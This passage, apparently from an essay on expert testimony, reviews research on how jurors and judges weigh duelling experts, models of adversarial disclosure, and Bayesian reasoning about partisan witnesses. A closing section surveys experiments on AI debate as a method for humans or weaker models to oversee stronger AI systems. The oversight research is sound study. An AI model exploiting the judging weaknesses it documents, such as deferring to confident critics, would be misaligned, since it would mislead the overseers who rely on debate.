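
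### Attacking the argument or the person

Cross-examination can reveal that a study had no control group, which gives jurors a reason to doubt the study no matter who ran it. It can also reveal a witness's fee, which gives jurors a reason to doubt the witness's judgment but doesn't help them choose between two opposing toxicologists who are both well paid.

People are nevertheless easily swayed by attacks on the person making a claim. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) had 439 students and 199 other adults read unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Some then read that the study had no control group, and others that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. On a six-point scale, reading about flaws in the research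 lowered students' support for the claims by an average of 0.63 points, and reading about conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.59. Among the other adults, the drops were 0.57 and 0.83, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Calling the scientist sloppy had no reliable effect. Nobody in this experiment answered the accusations, whereas an expert in court could.

Answering an attack on their credibility may not help experts much. Austin describes a 1990 experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders in which a lawyer began cross-examining an expert with a question that attacked her credibility. Readers of the transcript rated her lower whether she admitted the charge, denied it, or never answered because the lawyer withdrew the question. Austin also describes an experiment by Cooper and Neuhaus in which jurors marked down a highly paid expert who testified often,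 but only when his testimony was hard to follow. So attacks over pay may work best on jurors who are least able to check the science themselves.

Some questions about bias do bear on the argument, because they concern how the expert formed his opinion. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations*, asked jurors at a county courthouse to consider a forensic dentist's evidence. Jurors found the dentist less credible when the lawyer asked how subjective his interpretation was and whether he had seen potentially biasing information that he didn't need for the task. A listener can use the answers to compare him with an expert who worked without such information.

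### Objections and replies

What cross-examination exposes depends on the lawyer's skill. A bad study may go unchallenged if the lawyer is poor, and a good lawyer may make a sound study look shabby. Experienced expert witnesses also know how to give short answers, concede harmless points and avoid vouching for textbooks. The experiments provide little evidence about these skills, because researchers wrote both the questions and the answers.

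Defenders of cross-examination can fairly reply that real lawyers have more help than those in the experiments, who worked from a written summary. The manufacturer's lawyer has months to prepare, and his own toxicologist can tell him what to ask. He can also question the opposing expert before trial. In *Engilis*, questions about the plaintiff's weight led the cancer doctor to concede that he couldn't say whether the man was obese, and the judge excluded the doctor's opinion, so jurors never had to understand the flaw. Experts who expect such questions may also drop their weakest claims before they write a report, and an experiment that begins with finished testimony can't measure that benefit.

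Hiring an adviser doesn't help when the adviser shares the other expert's mistake. Before anyone tested the supposed signs of a deliberate fire, a second arson investigator might well have trusted them too.

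## How do juries and judges choose between duelling experts?

In the solvent trial, one toxicologist tells the jurors that the solvent damaged the worker's kidneys, and another tells them that it didn't. To find out how jurors handle such a conflict, researchers have interviewed and recorded real jurors and have run mock trials in which the researchers control the evidence. In the interviews and recordings, jurors mostly seem careful and wary of hired experts, but mock jurors often miss serious flaws in the evidence and are swayed by an expert's credentials or pay.

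### What real jurors say about experts

*Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (Ivković and Hans, 2003) used interviews with 55 jurors from seven civil trials to model what makes an expert credible. These jurors had judged both the witness and the testimony. *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* (Diamond, 2006) cites a survey in which 30% of jurors said that experts had given biased testimony. In Diamond's own work with Jonathan Casper, jurors thought experts were fairly competent but expected them to favour the side that had called them. Experiments on allegiance make that a sensible expectation, though it applies to both sides' experts.

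In interviews, jurors may remember being more methodical than they were. Diamond adds that they were busy deciding a case and weren't keeping track of how they did it. Recordings would be better, but they are very rare. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel taped several civil juries for the first major American study of juries, at the University of Chicago. Someone played one of the tapes at a conference for judges, and the uproar led to a law against recording federal juries for any purpose, including research.

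Arizona later made an exception to study the effects of changes its courts had made to how juries work, such as letting jurors send written questions to witnesses. The state's supreme court let Diamond and her colleagues videotape deliberations on condition that only the researchers saw the tapes. According to the American Bar Foundation (2007), 95% of the jurors they approached agreed. The researchers filmed the juries in fifty civil trials.

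Jurors in those trials sent 257 questions to experts. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of the research, reports that only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, and a third were about causation. In one malpractice case, a patient blamed his partial paralysis on nerve damage from treatment, while the defence expert blamed an infection or some other illness. A juror asked how soon after nerve damage the paralysis would appear, and the defence expert said immediately. The jurors returned to the timing three times during deliberations, decided that it didn't fit the patient's account, and found for the defence.

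It was a good question, and the jurors used the answer intelligently. But the answer came from one side's expert, and we can't tell from the recording whether he was right.

The tapes also showed that the jurors who understood the evidence best taught the rest and tended to have the most influence. Diamond and Casper saw something similar in a simulated price-fixing case that depended on a statistician's testimony. Jurors who had taken a statistics course understood him better than the others and were more likely to become foreperson, the juror who leads the discussion.

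Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, rated how defensible the verdicts were in thirteen long or technical jury trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely. By Hans's account, he found eleven verdicts highly or moderately defensible and two hard to defend. In a trade secrets case, the jurors seemed baffled by the chemistry, but all except one favoured a sensible outcome, because the case didn't depend on understanding the chemistry as a chemist would. These are one scholar's ratings of a small and unusual set of trials, and a defensible verdict may still be wrong.

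### Credentials, pay and difficult testimony

Psychologists distinguish two ways of responding to attempts to persuade us. In central processing, we think about the reasons. In peripheral processing, we rely on clues about the speaker, such as a famous university or a large fee, usually because we can't follow the reasons or don't care enough to try.

In a 1996 study with mock jurors, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel found that an expert's credentials mattered more when the testimony was complex. In the experiment by Cooper and Neuhaus mentioned earlier, jurors distrusted a highly paid expert (the "hired gun" effect) only when the testimony was hard to follow. Salerno and colleagues, summarizing this research, add that complex language makes mock jurors less likely to notice flaws in the science. So jurors seem to rely most on clues about the witness, such as credentials and pay, in cases where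 they especially need to judge the science.

Experience has a similar effect. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) describes an online experiment and a more realistic simulation in which jurors heard forensic evidence that two samples matched. According to Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, jurors found identical evidence stronger when the examiner was highly experienced and had an impressive background.

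Trusting an experienced examiner can be reasonable, because they may make fewer mistakes and someone who can't check the work has to rely on something. But experience is a poor guide if the examiner's whole field is unreliable, as arson investigation once was. Lawyers can also easily exploit this trust, because both sides choose experts knowing that jurors will hear about the experts' credentials.

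Diamond doubts that jurors simply defer to an impressive expert they can't understand. In her research with Casper, jurors who couldn't follow an expert were less influenced by him. This is compatible with the finding that jurors defer to credentials if their reaction depends on how difficult the testimony is. When they can roughly follow it but can't evaluate it, they may rely on the expert's credentials. When they can't follow it at all, they may ignore it. Either reaction could hurt a sound expert, since lawyers can make a weak opinion simple and impressive, and some sound opinions are hard to explain.

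### Scepticism without sensitivity

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected opposing evidence to help jurors deal with shaky science. To help, opposing evidence must make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the science, not just more sceptical of every expert. The made-up ratings below, on a scale of 1 to 10, illustrate the difference.

| | Trust in an expert with a sound study | Trust in an expert with a flawed study |
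|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 7 | 5 |
| Opposing expert adds only scepticism | 5 | 3 |
| Opposing expert adds sensitivity | 8 | 3 |

Levett and Kovera looked for these patterns in 2008. They gave members of the public a written criminal trial in which the defence expert relied on either high- or low-quality research. Some participants read only that expert's testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticised the first expert's methods or did not discuss them.

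Testimony from the opposing expert made participants more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good. It also led to more guilty verdicts, and it made no difference whether the opposing expert had explained what was wrong with the research. Hans points out that participants did recognise that the better research was better, but the opposing expert did not make them better at judging quality.

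Opposing experts have been more effective in later experiments. Hans describes one from 2021 in which Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett gave mock jurors testimony from a prosecution expert who had matched the defendant's fingerprints to a crime scene. A defence expert could neutralise that evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge, or that it excluded the defendant. One who discussed methods and substantial error rates had less effect. In 2024, however, Garrett and other colleagues found that a defence expert could weaken a firearms examiner's testimony by describing research on the limits of such examinations.

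These results are good news only if the prosecution's evidence deserved to be weakened. A hired expert can call a clear print too poor to judge as easily as a smudged one. To show that jurors are sensitive to the quality of the evidence, an experiment would have to compare the two and find that the rebuttal weakened the prosecution's evidence more when the print was smudged. In the fingerprint experiment, stating a contrary conclusion weakened that evidence more than explaining error rates did. That should worry anyone who wants jurors to weigh reasons, because a party can nearly always find an expert to state a contrary conclusion.

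### Paying experts to mislead

Researchers who study real verdicts rarely know which side was right. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, avoided this difficulty by replacing the trial with maths problems from the SAT, the American college admission test. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing if they left the problem blank.

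In the basic version with experts, the researchers picked two participants at random before each problem and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the other participants to choose "a" or "b". One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right, and the other earned 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. Listeners knew that one expert wanted to help them and the other wanted to mislead them, but not which was which.

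The researchers then fined experts for lying in some rounds. In others, they checked the experts' statements and replaced false ones with true ones. In others still, they let the experts exchange written reasons up to three times and showed listeners the transcript. The table gives average earnings in cents per problem, estimated from a statistical model. The weaker participants are those with SAT maths scores below the group's median.

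| What listeners had | Weaker participants | Stronger participants | Everyone, hard problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 2 |
| Two opposed experts | 7 | 19 | 13 |
| Opposed experts, $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 36 |
| Opposed experts, $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 40 |
| Opposed experts, every statement checked | 26 | 32 | 38 |
| Opposed experts exchanging reasons | 27 | 34 | 12 |

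Someone who answers every problem is right about 57% of the time if they average 7 cents, which is not much better than guessing, and about 85% of the time if they average 35 cents. So opposed experts alone did not help the weaker participants, but even a $1 fine helped them a great deal. The fine's effect was surprising, because a misleading expert could gain as much as $5.50 by fooling everyone and so could still profit.

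Letting the experts exchange reasons also helped, but not on hard problems, where listeners earned 12 cents when the experts exchanged reasons and 13 cents when they didn't. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most people couldn't follow the reasons, or that the experts stopped arguing about the maths and called each other liars.

*Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), the same pair's earlier paper on these experiments, sounds more optimistic, concluding that competition brings out enough truth to improve decisions. The 2009 paper explains part of the difference. Opposed experts did help when both told the truth and therefore gave the same answer. Listeners assumed that rivals who agreed were probably right, and that assumption was usually correct. Jurors in the solvent trial can likewise treat anything both toxicologists accept, such as the amount of solvent in the factory air, as probably right.

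The strongest results depend on the researchers knowing the right answer, which let them fine every lie and correct every false statement. No court has that knowledge. A court can prosecute an expert for perjury, but it would have to prove that the expert didn't believe the opinion, and many partisan experts do believe theirs. Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe this century. The participants were also better at maths than most jurors are likely to be. Even the group described as weaker included people who had scored higher than 80% of test-takers.

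### Would a judge choose better?

People who distrust juries often want judges to decide technical cases. Kalven and Zeisel asked judges who had presided over jury trials how they would have decided the same cases. The judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases, both criminal and civil. If each found for the plaintiff about half the time and their decisions were unrelated, they would agree in only about half of civil cases. Later studies have also found substantial agreement. When the two disagree in a criminal case, the judge would usually have convicted. When they disagree in a civil case, neither strongly favours plaintiffs or defendants.

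Judges and juries also disagree about as often in complicated trials as in simple ones. Hans infers from this that confusion isn't the main cause of disagreement, because confused juries should disagree with the judge more often when the evidence is hard. Her argument works if judges understand the hard evidence. If judges are also confused, and rely on the same impressions of the witnesses as juries do, judge and jury could agree for bad reasons. The studies don't separate cases in which both followed the better expert from cases in which both followed the worse one.

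Judges probably share jurors' weaknesses. Hans cites a survey in which only 7.35% of federal judges had majored in science or technology, and experiments in which judges made many of the same intuitive errors as other people. Many judges also have trouble with the Daubert factors, as described earlier. In a 1999 study by Redding and Reppucci, law students and state judges rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own views. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, warn that judges and jurors may both struggle to resolve conflicts between experts.

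One advantage of a jury over a single judge is that it is more likely to include someone who understands the evidence. If 7% of people knew enough to help with the evidence in a particular trial, a judge sitting alone would have a 7% chance of being one of them. A jury of twelve would have a 58% chance of including at least one, and a jury of six would have a 35% chance. Lawyers may reduce those chances by removing such people during jury selection, and a knowledgeable juror can help only if the others recognise that they are worth listening to.

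A judge who decides a case without a jury normally has to explain the decision. When Judge Cote excluded the experts in the Tylenol litigation, the appeals court could review her reasons and reject some of them. An American jury gives no reasons, so an appeals court usually can't tell whether the jurors understood the experts.

### Why recordings and mock trials disagree

The evidence that jurors are careful comes mostly from watching what they discuss, while the evidence that they rely on surface clues comes mostly from testing whether they can tell good science from bad. Both findings could be true, since people can try hard at something and still do it badly.

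Salerno and her colleagues, whose mock juries heard one sound expert and one weak one, measured both the deliberations and the verdicts. Of the 1,642 remarks the students made about the experts, about 80% were about the substance of the testimony and only 14% were about things like credentials, pay or manner. Yet most of the juries failed to agree on the verdict that fitted the sound study, either choosing the wrong one or running out of time. A researcher who had only the recordings would probably have thought the juries had judged the experts well. Juries that talked more were, if anything, less likely to get it right, although the researchers had not planned to test this and treat it as tentative.

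Juries were more likely to reach the right verdict when a larger share of their remarks were about the experts themselves, such as their credentials or pay. This was true when cross-examination had exposed the weak study's flaws, and when the remarks came from students who already favoured the sound expert. These students were more persuasive when they added a personal comment, such as one about the other expert's fee, to their scientific arguments. Both experts had similar credentials and pay, so these comments weren't good evidence, but they seem to have won over jurors who were unmoved by the science.

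The type of case probably explains some of the remaining difference. Of the fifty Arizona trials, 47 were tort cases (claims for injury or damage), many of them about things like car accidents and sore necks. Jurors can check an expert's claims about these against their own experience. In mock trials, researchers often use flaws that people find hard to spot. Hans cites a national survey in which only 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. The solvent case, with its studies of exposed workers, is closer to the mock trials than to a dispute over a rear-end collision.

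Many mock trials also leave out deliberation, one of the jury's main strengths. Hans and her colleagues tested mock jurors on DNA evidence before and after they deliberated, and those with less formal education gained the most. But deliberation can spread knowledge only if someone on the jury already has it. In Salerno's experiment, discussion reliably improved jurors' judgments only after a lawyer had pointed out the weak study's flaws. Without that help, students who didn't much enjoy thinking hard became slightly less accurate as they talked, though this result was borderline.

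Some of the Arizona jurors may also have been more conscientious than usual because they knew they were on camera. But the jurors were deciding what would happen to real people, whereas the students in Salerno's study were earning course credit.

### When two experts cancel out

Jurors who can't tell which expert is better may decide that the two opinions cancel out, which can waste a lot of information. Suppose one toxicologist says that a solvent causes kidney disease and another says it doesn't. The first is right 90% of the time on questions like this, and the second 60%. Assume for simplicity that their mistakes are independent, that neither opinion depends on who is paying, and that the jurors began with no view either way.

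A juror who starts at 50% and knows which expert is better should put the chance that the solvent causes the disease at about 86%. If it does cause the disease, the better expert has a 90% chance of saying so and the other has a 40% chance of wrongly denying it, so the chance of hearing these two opinions is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. That makes the odds six to one, or about 86%. A juror who has no idea which expert is better should stay at 50%, and one who can pick the better expert 70% of the time should end up at 64%. Even a modest ability to tell which expert is better therefore helps the juror, but scepticism alone does not.

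Cancelling also favours one side. Because the worker has the burden of proof, the manufacturer's expert only has to convince the jurors that the experts disagree, not that the solvent is safe. In Levett and Kovera's experiment, the defence expert's evidence lost force, and guilty verdicts went up.

Courts can still do worse when they hear only one side's expert. One of the two verdicts that Lempert found hard to defend came from a trial over asbestosis, a lung disease, in which several plaintiffs were ill to different degrees. Their expert said that the disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that it varies from person to person, and the jurors awarded damages on the assumption that everyone would become as sick as the worst-affected plaintiff. An opposing expert could have corrected that mistake by supplying the missing fact. Helping is much harder when the jurors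 have all the facts but can't tell whose interpretation is better.

A legislative committee can end up in the same position if one scientist testifies that AI could wipe out humanity and another that the idea is fanciful. Members who can't judge the arguments may conclude only that the experts disagree. Since no burden of proof settles the matter, existing policy will probably stay in place, even if one scientist had much better reasons than the other.

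That assumes the members had no firm opinion to start with. In a 1979 experiment that Hans describes, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each group was more convinced by the study that agreed with it, and after reading both, the groups disagreed more than before. Scientific knowledge may not prevent this. In a study of opinion on climate change, people who knew more science were more biased when they evaluated scientific information about it. A hearing with one expert on each side could therefore leave undecided members undecided and make the others more certain.

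## When does a contest between interested experts bring out the truth?

In Boudreau and McCubbins's maths experiment, two opposed experts did not help the weaker listeners, yet courts still rely on opposed experts. Economists have tried to work out when that makes sense. Their models leave out most of what happens in a courtroom, but they precisely define the conditions a contest between interested parties must meet to inform someone who knows less than either of them.

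### What silence gives away

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied parties who can hide evidence but can't fake it. Suppose the solvent manufacturer has measured how many workers in every thousand its solvent makes ill. The answer is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and jurors think each equally likely. The company wants them to believe the number is low, and it can either show them the study or keep quiet.

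Trusting jurors infer nothing from the company's silence and assume the result is the average, 3. The company therefore shows them a 1 or a 2 and hides a 4 or a 5. Showing or hiding a 3 makes no difference. When the company hides a 4 or a 5, these jurors still believe the result is 3, while the actual result averages 4.5.

More sophisticated jurors ask why the company is silent, and keep asking:

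| What silence could mean | Jurors' estimate if the company is silent | Results the company would rather show |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | None |

Jurors who follow this reasoning to the end assume the worst about whatever the company withholds. The company then does best to reveal any result except a 5, the worst one, so jurors can infer a 5 from its silence. Vague answers don't help either, because jurors take "no more than 4" to mean 4. Jurors can therefore learn the truth from one interested party, without an opponent. But they have to know that the study exists, what it might have found and which result the company would prefer. If the company never ran a study, they will unfairly hold its silence against it.

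Real listeners tend not to be suspicious enough about what they aren't shown. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of this game. Players with information showed the good news and held back the bad, and many receivers made this mistake, at least without repeated feedback. Jurors generally hear one case and get no feedback.

An opponent can make up for this. If the worker's lawyer has a copy of the same study, it doesn't matter how trusting the jurors are. He shows them the study if the answer is 4 or 5, the company shows it if the answer is 1 or 2, and neither side needs to if the answer is 3. Whenever the jurors are wrong, the side hurt by their mistake has the study and can use it to correct them.

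Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, build a more general model in which a party can add to what the others have revealed but can't take any of it away. More competition never makes the result less informative in this model, but they assume that evidence costs nothing to produce. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is expensive, each party may disclose less because it expects the other to disclose more, and an additional party can leave the listener worse off.

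### Two advocates or one investigator?

Evidence has to be found before anyone can hide it, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may search harder for it than one neutral investigator. The paper assumes that whoever pays for the search can't see how hard anyone looked and can base rewards only on the final decision.

Suppose a regulator is reviewing the legal limit for the solvent. A search for evidence that supports tightening the limit has a 40% chance of succeeding, and so does a search for evidence that supports loosening it. If both searches succeed or both fail, the regulator leaves the limit unchanged.

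An investigator who earns a bonus when the limit changes has a 40% chance of earning it if she searches on one side only. If she searches on both, she earns it when she finds exactly one piece of evidence, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The second search adds only eight percentage points, and if she finds both pieces, she is tempted to hide one. Paying her when the limit stays the same would be worse, because she could earn the money by finding nothing.

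An advocate earns the bonus only if the limit moves her way. The chance of that is zero if she doesn't search and 24% if she does (a 0.4 chance that she finds something, times a 0.6 chance that her opponent finds nothing). The same bonus therefore gives her three times as much incentive to search as it gives the investigator to make the second search.

This is an argument against an investigator whom nobody can supervise. It is much weaker if the regulator can read her notes, question her about what she tried and pay her for the hours she worked.

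Advocates also search selectively, and a naive jury may mistake the studies they present for a fair sample. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) argue in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* that such a jury can still reach the decision it would make with full information, even if it starts out biased, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

The reason is that useful evidence costs less for the side that is right. In a simple version of the model, 70% of studies find that the solvent does harm, and both sides pay the same price for a study. The worker's side has to buy about 1.4 studies on average to get one it can use, while the manufacturer has to buy about 3.3. If both have the same amount at stake, and each stops buying when another useful study would no longer be worth its cost, the jury sees seven results showing harm for every three that don't. Jurors who just count the results get the right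 answer, 70%. If they began with a bias towards the manufacturer, the manufacturer would buy fewer studies, which would cancel out the bias.

The result depends heavily on the stakes. If the manufacturer's stake in the verdict is twice as large, perhaps because other workers are waiting to sue, the same calculation gives 54%. Kobayashi and Froeb's later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000), compared a decision based on each side's most favourable evidence with one based on a neutral investigator's average. The parties had better information, but the investigator had no bias, and neither method was always better.

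Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, assumes a better-informed neutral decision-maker, who knows on average as much as the two parties. A contest between the parties still works better than his own investigation, because he can place the burden of proof on whichever party makes the contest most informative.

Suppose jurors start at 50% on whether the solvent is harmful. The manufacturer has evidence that settles the question 90% of the time, the worker has it 30% of the time, and each side hides whatever would hurt its case. At trial, neither side produces anything. If the solvent is harmful, the manufacturer would always stay silent, and the worker would have nothing to show 70% of the time. If it is harmless, the worker would always stay silent, but the manufacturer would have nothing to show only 10% of the time. The odds are therefore seven to one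 that the solvent is harmful, or about 88%. If a neutral investigator had found nothing, the jurors would still be at 50%.

On this reasoning, the party more likely to have the evidence should bear the burden of proof. Ordinary civil courts put it on the plaintiff, who knows less than the defendant in the solvent case, and rely on disclosure rules to give the plaintiff the missing evidence.

### How far should a partisan's word move a listener?

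Experts on AI often give the public no document to check, only their word that the danger is real or that it isn't. What that word is worth depends on how likely they were to say it anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts it this way:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of one to nine. The first witness would warn with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.90 if it weren't. Her warning multiplies the odds by about 1.06 and raises the listener's estimate to about 10.5%. The second witness would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it weren't. His warning multiplies the odds by four and raises the estimate to about 31%.

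| Witness | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always warns | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Responds to the evidence | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Nearly always reassures | 0.10 | 0.05 | 18% | 9.5% |

A listener who hears a warning from the first witness and reassurance from the third is back at exactly 10%. Partisans are much more informative when they say something unexpected. For example, reassurance from the woman who nearly always warns cuts the estimate almost in half.

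A predictable witness may still be right. Her warning raises the estimate a little, and a listener who lowers it because she is "always saying that" is making a mistake. Ten witnesses like her, each with independent reasons, would raise it to 16%. But such witnesses have usually read the same papers and each other's work, so ten warnings may be little stronger as evidence than one.

These probabilities are hard to estimate. The manufacturer's toxicologist blamed the solvent in none of his 31 cases, which suggests that he nearly always reassures, but all 31 cases may have been weak. With AI catastrophe, nobody can count how often an expert warned when the danger turned out to be real. A listener can at least find out whether new evidence has ever changed the expert's estimate, and in which direction.

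The discount also applies only to what listeners must take on the expert's word. If an expert who habitually warns of danger describes an experiment that others can repeat, listeners should compare how likely the result would be if the danger were real with how likely it would be if it weren't, regardless of who reports it. They should still ask what other experiments there were. In an experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), people tried to influence a listener with true evidence picked from a larger pool. Picking the evidence often distorted the message more than concealing it did, although some people were reluctant to deceive and revealed more than their own interests would predict.

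### What the contest needs

In the models, competition between experts works best when listeners can verify what each side shows them. *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2021) found that competition led people to disclose more verifiable information and left recipients better off. In *Welfare in Experimental News Markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2022), two equally informed people with conflicting interests could misreport what they knew, at a cost. Decision-makers who heard from both got no more information than those who heard from one. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but the contrast between their results fits the theory.

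Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, are more hopeful about exaggeration. In their model, each party exaggerates less when both testify than when only one does, because the decision-maker gives each claim less weight. But their decision-maker knows how much the parties exaggerate and corrects for it exactly, which a jury can't be expected to do.

Both sides also need access to the evidence. Without the lawyer's copy of the study, nobody would have corrected the trusting jurors. Similarly, when only an AI company has its test results, nobody outside the company can use them to correct people who trust its claims.

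A shortage of money on one side can skew the evidence from both. In a model by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, when evidence becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary gathers less and the rival gathers more. People in their laboratory behaved much as in the model. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, see the same weakness in adversarial criminal trials, where a party's wealth limits how much it can investigate. Unequal shopping for experts can mislead even a juror who takes the midpoint between the two sides' estimates. If the manufacturer consults ten of the toxicologists in the earlier example and the worker only two, the midpoint between their chosen witnesses is about 45%, although the average toxicologist says 50%.

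Finally, the two sides must want opposite things. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that when one side's gain is always the other's loss, the truth comes out in most cases. A lawsuit over money is fairly close to that, but public argument about AI often isn't. A company looking for investors and a campaigner looking for strict laws may both benefit if people think AI will soon be extremely powerful, in which case neither has much reason to publicise evidence that it is less capable than it looks. Someone with a different interest would have to produce that evidence.

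### AI systems as the advocates

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human or a weaker AI. They hoped this would let people supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves, on the theory that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. The experiments that followed are also useful tests of the adversarial method, because the researchers know the right answers.

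In the best-known early result, from Khan and colleagues in 2024, AI debaters could read a long passage that human judges couldn't see, and the judges answered difficult questions about it with up to 88% accuracy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the benefit shrinks when judges can read the passage too. So some of it probably came from debaters finding the relevant lines, not from judges getting better at weighing arguments. Jurors need that kind of help when the evidence is in thousands of pages of company records, but it is less useful when two toxicologists interpret the same studies differently.

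In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people had already made up their minds. They asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, whether specific claims about it were true. In some sessions, two copies of an AI model argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources and taking questions. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

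| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Everyone | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Both groups gained about seven points from the debates, which is encouraging after the death penalty experiment, in which mixed evidence pushed people's views further apart. The sceptics also improved with a single adviser, and their additional gain from debate was not statistically significant. But when the adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only about half the time.

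In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants judged claims about scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants chose between two more specific statements, read a short debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy did not reliably change (51% before, 49% after).

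That is a real improvement, but 58% isn't much better than a coin toss, and the percentages imply a sample of roughly 90 people, so the true rate could be no better than chance. Part of the gain may have come from misled people losing faith in a false belief and then guessing. Confidence was some guide to who had learned something. In a larger pool of participants who had read a debate, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of answers held with at least 75% confidence. Voting in small groups also worked fairly well, with 63% of group decisions correct after the debate, but discussing the debate in small groups added nothing.

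These experiments suggest that people with no expertise, and even people with firm opinions, do better when they hear both sides than when they hear one advocate. They don't show that a debate is better than advice from a neutral expert, because the single advisers were advocates too, and wrong about half the time. Both debaters were also copies of the same model, so the false side never had the better speaker or the bigger budget. Every question had a known answer, as in the maths experiment. If neither side has the decisive facts, as with forecasts of AI catastrophe, a debate can't bring them out.

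Sincerity may have helped the true side. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, at least in front of an AI judge. If models mostly hold true beliefs about settled science, this gives the true side an advantage. That advantage would not help jurors choose between two sincere human experts.

Results with AI judges vary. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised one model's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while another's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Tests by Elasky and colleagues suggest an explanation. In these tests, one model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second criticised it and a weaker third judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge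 checked the criticism for itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking once there was a critic, treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. A single criticism produced almost all the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

The weakest judges may do better when experts cooperate than when they compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI experts worked through their disagreements together, step by step. The weakest AI judges did about 6% better with the joint procedure than with debate, while the stronger ones did about 3 or 4% worse, probably because they could learn something from seeing the experts argue against each other.

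## Do court-appointed, joint or blinded experts do better?

A judge who doubts that two hired toxicologists will bring out the truth can, depending on the country, choose an expert herself, make the two sides share one, or question their experts together. A lawyer can also hire an expert who doesn't know which side is asking. All of these loosen the tie between an expert and one side's lawyer, but somebody still has to choose the expert.

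### Why American judges rarely appoint anyone

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert, whether or not a party has asked for one. The judge may invite both sides to suggest names but need not choose from them. The court-appointed expert must tell both sides her findings, and either side can depose her, call her to testify and cross-examine her. In most civil cases the parties pay her, in shares the judge decides. The parties can still call their own experts, so the jury in the solvent case might hear three toxicologists instead of two.

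Judges have had the power to appoint their own experts since 1975 but seldom use it. Joe Cecil of the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education office of the federal courts, began studying the subject in 1990. He found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than actual appointments, according to CancerNetwork's *Judges urged to appoint their own expert witnesses*. For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging surveyed every active federal trial judge and telephoned those who had appointed an expert. Only about a fifth of the judges who replied to the survey had ever done so.

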